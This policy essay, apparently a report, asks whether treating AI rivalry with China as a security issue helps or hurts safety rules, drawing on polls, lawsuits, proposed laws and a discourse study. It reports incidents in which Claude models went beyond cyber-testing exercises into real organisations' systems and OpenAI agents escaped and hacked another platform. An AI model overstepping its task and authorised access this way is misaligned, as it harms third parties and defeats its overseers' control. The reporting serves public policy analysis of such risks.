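| Balara, December 2025 | Registered voters | A careful approach, to manage risks | Rapid progress, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 to 2 in 10 for care |
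| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Less strict rules | A majority for stricter rules |

The Gallup margin is the largest but the least informative, because the question did not mention China or specify which rules were at stake, and few people will oppose safety and data security in general. The Change Research question is a better test because it states the trade-off, and more Republicans still favoured regulation than opposed it.

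These voters also care about the competition. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and in March 2025 Change Research found majority support for slowing China's AI development. People want both safety and a lead, and choose safety when a pollster makes them choose. But they give up nothing by choosing it in a poll, and none of the questions described what falling behind would involve. Their answers might depend on whether it meant losing a war or losing sales.

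*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared preferences for different kinds of AI regulation in several countries. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Rivalry may explain why the two leading AI powers differ from the rest, but people in a powerful country may also expect their own government's rules to be enough.

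### Does talk of a race change minds?

Comparing polls cannot show what a message does to the people who hear it. That takes an experiment in which chance decides who gets the message, and the most relevant one dates from 2019. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers told every respondent that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing else. Each of the others read one of three short articles:

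- a National Security Council official urged heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China;
- Elon Musk warned of the dangers of an arms race, which the article said could make a catastrophic war more likely;
- Stephen Hawking called for using AI for the good of all people, in an article with the same warning about war.

Respondents then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the race, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The article about staying ahead had little effect on either answer. Only the Musk article made a clear difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%, but it had little effect on support for cooperation.

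This experiment is weak evidence that security talk does not change people's views. All participants had already read about an arms race, so the experiment could not measure the effect of the race story. The Hawking article contained the same warning about war as the Musk article but had no comparable effect, so the Musk result may be due to the quotation or to chance. The researchers also asked about weapons and cooperation, not about safety rules.

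Mentioning a rival seems to change some survey answers. In the 2025 Gallup survey, support for developing autonomous weapons rose from 39% to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that other nations had built them first. In an older poll, America's New Majority Project asked people to consider the threat of China leading the world in AI and then repeated a question about how fast to develop it. The share who wanted the fastest possible development rose to 33%, apparently from 19%, but was still a minority. The poll had no comparison group, so some people may have changed their answer because they guessed what the pollster wanted.

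A similar experiment on distillation would be simple. Researchers could show Anthropic's accusation to a random half of their sample, then ask everyone how much they trust the companies and the government, and whether they support safety rules.

### Why people might not believe the companies

American AI companies that accuse others of theft have been accused of it too. In December 2025, writers including the journalist John Carreyrou sued six American AI companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for training on pirated books. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025) quotes the writers as alleging a "deliberate act of theft". xAI replied, "Legacy Media Lies", and Perplexity said it does not index books.

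AI companies usually defend training on published work as fair use, which copyright law allows without permission. In 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco accepted this defence for Anthropic's training on books but not for the pirated copies it had kept, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The companies can also point out that distillers used false accounts to get around a ban. But authors have the better claim to ownership, since copyright protects their books and probably doesn't protect Claude's answers.

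The charge of hypocrisy mainly weakens the complaint about theft. It hardly affects the warning that copied models lack safeguards, which could be true even if the company giving the warning had trained on pirated books. Officials who talk about "theft" are therefore using the argument that critics can most easily turn against the companies.

A second weakness is that the companies keep most of their evidence private. Anthropic partly answers this by saying that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors. It could add that publishing its records would expose customers and teach distillers how to avoid detection. Those are good reasons not to publish, but an independent examiner could still inspect the records in confidence. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI systems, and only 37% wanted each company to do it. People who don't want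 a company to judge its own products may also not want to rely on its claims about a competitor's products.

The companies also benefit from being believed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that some people who talk about a race with China have legitimate concerns, but that others want government contracts or looser rules. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told the publication that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) says that warnings of danger in general also help companies with investors, because they reinforce the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely.

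Axios adds that the same message frightens customers, and cites an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26% viewed AI positively. That fear counts against the theory that the warnings are just marketing. The companies can also point to sacrifices. Anthropic says it gave up revenue from customers who distilled its models, and Dario Amodei has proposed legal limits that would bind his own company, though a White House adviser called the plan "regulatory capture". These make a warning more believable, but they don't show that the company's preferred solution is right. In May, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found that Musk's warnings about AI had made an impression on many respondents, but a majority did not trust him to manage the danger.

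### A suit built on the companies' own warnings

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, asking the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The nonprofits are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

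Much of the nonprofits' case consists of statements by the companies' leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and a statement in Anthropic's stock market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Near the start of the complaint, the nonprofits write that "Defendants are not wrong" about the danger and, in the next paragraph, that the defendants "must be stopped".

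The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and Meta base their legal argument on California's law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including building AI that improves itself, developing superintelligence, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, and say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the danger.

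The quotations are better evidence of what the leaders believed than of how dangerous the models are. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, and Amodei's 25% is a guess. Recent incidents give the nonprofits stronger evidence. For example, in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped and then hacked another company's platform. But these incidents might justify stricter testing instead of a complete halt. A halt would also bind only the American defendants, since a court in San Francisco cannot stop work at DeepSeek.

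Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Florida had made a similar request in September, asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson had responded that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and wanted policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

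A slowdown carries legal risks too. In September, Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit that accuses four companies of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. The companies also face a suit for refusing to stop development.

In securitization theory, an audience that accepts a threat is also supposed to accept the speaker's emergency measures. The nonprofits accept the threat to humanity but see the speakers as its source. But they are campaigners, and most voters seem to want something less drastic. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that they preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only options were a temporary ban and no rules at all, they chose the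 ban by 63% to 17%.

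## Does treating AI competition as a security matter strengthen or weaken safety rules?

Most American voters want mandatory safety standards for AI, but Congress has not imposed any on frontier developers. Supporters of these standards disagree about whether security language helps their cause. It can convince politicians that AI is dangerous enough to regulate, but also that any rule that slows an American company helps China.

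### The case that it weakens them

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but it did not become law.

The race argument rests on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers down a great deal, and that being ahead protects a country better than oversight does. The article challenges the first with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But a gap in scores can close while the gap in time, about seven months on average, stays the same. Even so, a seven-month lead is a small gain for a permanent loss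 of oversight. Supporters of the race argument could reply that the lead would last if Chinese developers stopped copying. That reply is weak if, as the evidence suggests, copying is not the main cause of Chinese progress.

The article is less convincing about how much rules hurt competitiveness. Much of the research it cites concerns environmental regulation, where Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found generally small effects. Those findings may not apply to AI, because a foreign carmaker must meet American emissions standards to sell cars in America, while a Chinese lab that publishes its weights at home would escape an American testing requirement. The third assumption is easier to attack, because screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing models for dangerous abilities protect a country from terrorists whether or not it leads the race.

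Rivalry may also change how much danger officials accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) compares AI with nuclear power, whose safety limits date from the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life. Designers were to aim for a risk at least a thousand times lower. Starr thought that engineers in a democracy should measure a risk and let society decide how much to accept.

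Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI has no agreed safety limit, and that AI companies and some safety organisations have decided for themselves where to set one. They accuse both groups of using a supposed arms race and speculation about extinction to justify putting unreliable systems into military use. They also accuse them of "safety revisionism", which means borrowing terms from safety engineering and loosening their meaning. For example, engineers write a "safety case" to show that a system meets an agreed limit. Without an agreed limit, the term sounds rigorous, but outsiders cannot tell whether the model passed.

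The nuclear history doesn't entirely support the argument that rivalry weakens safety rules. Starr did his work during an arms race, so rivalry does not rule out strict limits. Official limits for AI never existed, so competition with China cannot have lowered them, though it may have discouraged governments from setting any.

The British and American governments narrowed the work of their AI safety institutes in 2025. In February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and he rejected it as a reason to restrict American companies.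 He still told CAISI to assess the AI systems of adversaries, including China, on security grounds and to look for foreign influence in them.

CAISI still tests American models under voluntary agreements, and the British institute continued to study how models behave when nobody intends harm. In 2026, one of the British institute's tests produced some of the clearest evidence of a danger unrelated to China.

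### When the dangerous model is American

In August the British institute reported on a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

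Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorization. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one case. A later search of 481 million found no others as serious.

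OpenAI's agents were responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face, which had to turn to a Chinese model for help. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

A government that looked for danger only in Chinese laboratories would have missed all of these incidents. Chip controls, ownership bans and defences against distillation could not have prevented them, because the models were being used by their developers or by testers the developers had chosen.

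By 23 July, members of the House had proposed a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, 51 House Democrats demanded explanations from OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause: "if you break it, you pay for it." But Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that senators split over whether slowing AI down would hand China the lead. Both sides used security language, which gave senators a reason to regulate AI if they saw the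 model as the danger, but a reason not to if they were more worried about falling behind.

### The case that it strengthens them

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should view AI "through a national security lens". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. They count uncontrolled AI as a security threat alongside rival states and terrorists, so their definition of security covers an American model that escapes human control.

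Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that races for dominance in AI endangers itself. If it loses control of its AI, every country is at risk, and if it keeps control, its rivals may fear for their survival. Rivals could therefore threaten to sabotage the project through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and expect it to deter reckless projects. The threat could also make reckless projects harder to prevent, because a government that fears sabotage has a reason to hide its most advanced work where outside safety testers could not inspect it.

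Their proposal to protect model weights is less speculative. Unlike a distiller, a thief who obtains the weights has the whole model. A company may be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service by itself, and governments have money and expertise that could help. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that such protection would benefit other countries too. If Washington made companies secure their weights against China, the weights would also be harder for criminals and terrorists to steal.

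In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive combines the two kinds of security argument. Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he says developers now need to slow down. He wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety but keep its export controls, which would help preserve the lead that a slowdown uses up.

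Amodei proposes five elements for a federal law. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators access like an employee's. The law would also limit how fast they could use AI to improve AI, and let the government control the pace of the most advanced work. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

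David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company was shaping the rules to suit itself. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many small companies that adapt models for business customers cannot. This objection is reasonable for a rule covering every model, but weaker for one limited to frontier models, which already cost far more to train than an audit would cost. But as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter, and a frontier rule would not cover these.

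Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that in September Sacks told the companies to slow down voluntarily and preferred product liability to a system of government approval. His objection to government approval concerns costs and government power, so it does not depend on arguments about China.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei's motives for a different reason. Karpf accepts that competition pushes companies towards carelessness, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace it wants to set, so a slowdown could preserve its lead. Putting the limits into law, as proposed, would partly address this concern, because officials would set the pace and Anthropic would have to obey.

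Much would still depend on who wrote the law. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill that limited government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Starr would have wanted elected politicians, not a developer, to choose that threshold, though Congress is free to change a company's draft. A threshold that high might also exclude some of the 2026 break-ins, which harmed real organisations but were not catastrophes.

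Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Amodei, by contrast, wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Such a bill could strengthen federal rules while removing stricter state ones.

### Has anyone spent a lead on safety?

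The argument that a lead gives developers time for caution depends on their using that time. The clearest case so far is Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off the work by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

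Six weeks is about a fifth of the average American lead over China. Amodei compared it instead with the gap between the leading American companies, which he wrote are "rarely more than a few months apart". The rival most likely to overtake a cautious American developer is another American developer. Unlike slowing China down, a rule binding all American companies would remove the pressure from domestic rivals.

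Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving future ones. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter article relaying a Reuters report, that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The difference makes sense if Anthropic fears falling behind its American competitors, but it also shows how little a company will restrict itself when its competitors don't have to do the same.

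A simple calculation shows what the longer wait might cost. If the lead is *G* months, each new model brings a wait of *w* months, and the wait costs a share *s* of the progress that developers would otherwise have made, then after *n* models the lead is

$$G_n = G - nsw$$

If a three-month wait for each model stopped all progress, a seven-month American lead would shrink to one month after two models. But researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. If they lost only a quarter of their progress, the lead would last through nine models. This calculation assumes that Chinese developers keep up their pace. To the extent that they rely on distillation, they would slow down too, because they would have fewer new American models to copy.

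Other evidence of caution is limited. OpenAI says it paused its most advanced training, and the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. The government itself has not used the lead to be more cautious. Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements, and Congress has not replaced them.

Anthropic's delay also protected its own property, because the theft of its model weights would be a commercial disaster, and outsiders have only the company's own account of its reasons. The delay did not obviously hurt the company, whose shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh. The lead has given individual companies time for weeks of extra work, well short of the six months that Leopold Aschenbrenner hoped a large lead would allow.

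### A study of security language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells have studied the choice between threat language and risk language most directly. They collected 25 "speech acts" from American government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, CNN and *The New York Times*. Each text had to come through an established channel and from someone with authority or influence. They then labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" or "adversary", drawing the first codes from securitization theory and adding others after an initial reading.

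"Security" was the most frequent code, used 1,367 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted how often two codes occurred together. Common codes tend to have higher raw counts, so the table adds the number of joint occurrences per 100 uses of the code at the top of each column.

| | With "risk" (1,135 uses) | With "threat" (383 uses) | With "adversary" (255 uses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 66 (5.8 per 100) | 7 (1.8 per 100) | 1 (0.4 per 100) |
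| Control | 106 (9.3 per 100) | 14 (3.7 per 100) | 13 (5.1 per 100) |
| Militarization | 27 (2.4 per 100) | 11 (2.9 per 100) | 18 (7.1 per 100) |

Writers who discussed risk were about three times as likely to discuss regulation as those who discussed threats. Writers who mentioned an adversary tended to discuss military matters and hardly ever discussed regulation.

Individual documents showed the same contrast. In President Biden's 2023 order, 20.3% of the codes concerned regulation and 1.6% concerned militarization. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which mentioned China 696 times, 3.3% concerned regulation and 10.7% concerned militarization. Two of the 25 texts treated AI as ordinary politics. Most of the technical organisations wrote about a danger to humanity, though Aschenbrenner's essay was an exception.

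Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's mandate shapes its language. They also considered whether the language depended on who was president, since most of the threat-based texts came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they had too few documents to tell.

One study of AI policy documents concludes that treating AI as a risk to be managed leads to more sustainable and cooperative responses than treating it as a threat. Its data cannot establish this, because the study measured what people wrote and did not compare later accidents, the strength of safety rules or the success of negotiations. Part of the result also follows from how the study defined risk language. It counted references to traditional regulation as a sign of such language, so risk-based texts were bound to mention regulation more often. The type of document also affects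 its content, since an executive order gives instructions to agencies and a commission on national security is supposed to write about the military.

The preference for risk management therefore rests on the theory and on the two scholars' reasoning. The scholars acknowledge that this approach has drawbacks, since constant talk of risk can make insecurity seem permanent and encourage people to monitor themselves. They also concede that a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every AI above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. This concession is serious because Amodei's proposed power to block training comes close to such a system.

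Elsewhere, the article more usefully argues that the effect depends on how people describe the threat and which protective measures they choose. The natural response to the danger that AI could help someone build a biological weapon is to restrict what AI can do, while the natural response to the danger that China will build better AI is to build faster. The events of 2026 fit this account. The break-ins led to bills to block unsafe models, while fear of losing to China gave senators a reason to hesitate. None of those bills had become law by early December.

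### Ways back to ordinary politics

If the problem comes mainly from treating China's progress as the danger, governments could go back to handling the distillation dispute under ordinary law and still regulate dangerous models. They have four ways to do this, each of which deals with a different part of the problem.

| Route | Would it stop false accounts? | Would it stop copying without permission? | Would copied models get safeguards? | Would it prevent accidents with American models? |
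|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement against account fraud | Some | Only where there is deception | No | No |
| Customer verification | Many | Partly | No | No |
| Licensed access to outputs | Some | Yes, for developers who buy a licence | Only if the licence requires them | No |
| Safety duties for all developers | No | No | Yes, within the law's reach | Some |

Sokhansanj favours enforcement against account fraud. *United States v. Cuomo* is a partial precedent, in which a federal appeals court upheld computer-misuse convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. Such enforcement would avoid creating a new property right in model outputs, but it would rarely reach anyone in China.

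Customer verification would require providers to check who is behind an account before selling access, much as banks check their customers. Hendrycks and colleagues include such checks among their measures against malicious use. The checks would make it harder for one reseller to open thousands of accounts, but a distiller could still buy answers from a customer with genuine identity documents. They would also burden people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and they would be a poor form of desecuritization if providers had to report suspicious customers to intelligence agencies.

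Under licensed access, American companies would sell Chinese developers the same training rights that Sequoia wants them to sell to American and allied firms. The seller could require the buyer to include refusals in its training data and to submit the finished model for testing. This would settle the complaint about payment and might do more for safety than a ban that developers evade. But it would not satisfy anyone whose main concern is the American lead, since the sale would narrow it. A licence would also be hard to enforce once the buyer had published its weights. Anthropic would have to lift its ban on Chinese-owned customers before it could sell one.

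Of the four, only safety duties would address the 2026 break-ins. A law could require every developer whose models exceed a certain capability to test them, secure its test environments and report incidents, whether in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Product liability would add a financial reason to comply, and it appeals to both Hawley and Sacks. The European Union's strict liability rules take effect on 9 December. But liability cannot replace testing in advance, because a court can award damages only after someone is harmed, and a company might be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

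Such duties would apply equally to copied and original models, so they are a good way to address the worry about missing safeguards. The US government could enforce them against a Chinese company that sold its models in the United States, but not against one that only published weights from China. For those models, it would need the Chinese government to impose similar duties, or would have to prepare its own defences against misuse.

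Sokhansanj suggests that before any of these choices is made, CAISI could study whether distillation improves dangerous abilities or removes safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models already offer the same help. If distillation added little, customer verification and licensing would matter mainly for the companies' revenue, and the case for safety duties would be unchanged.
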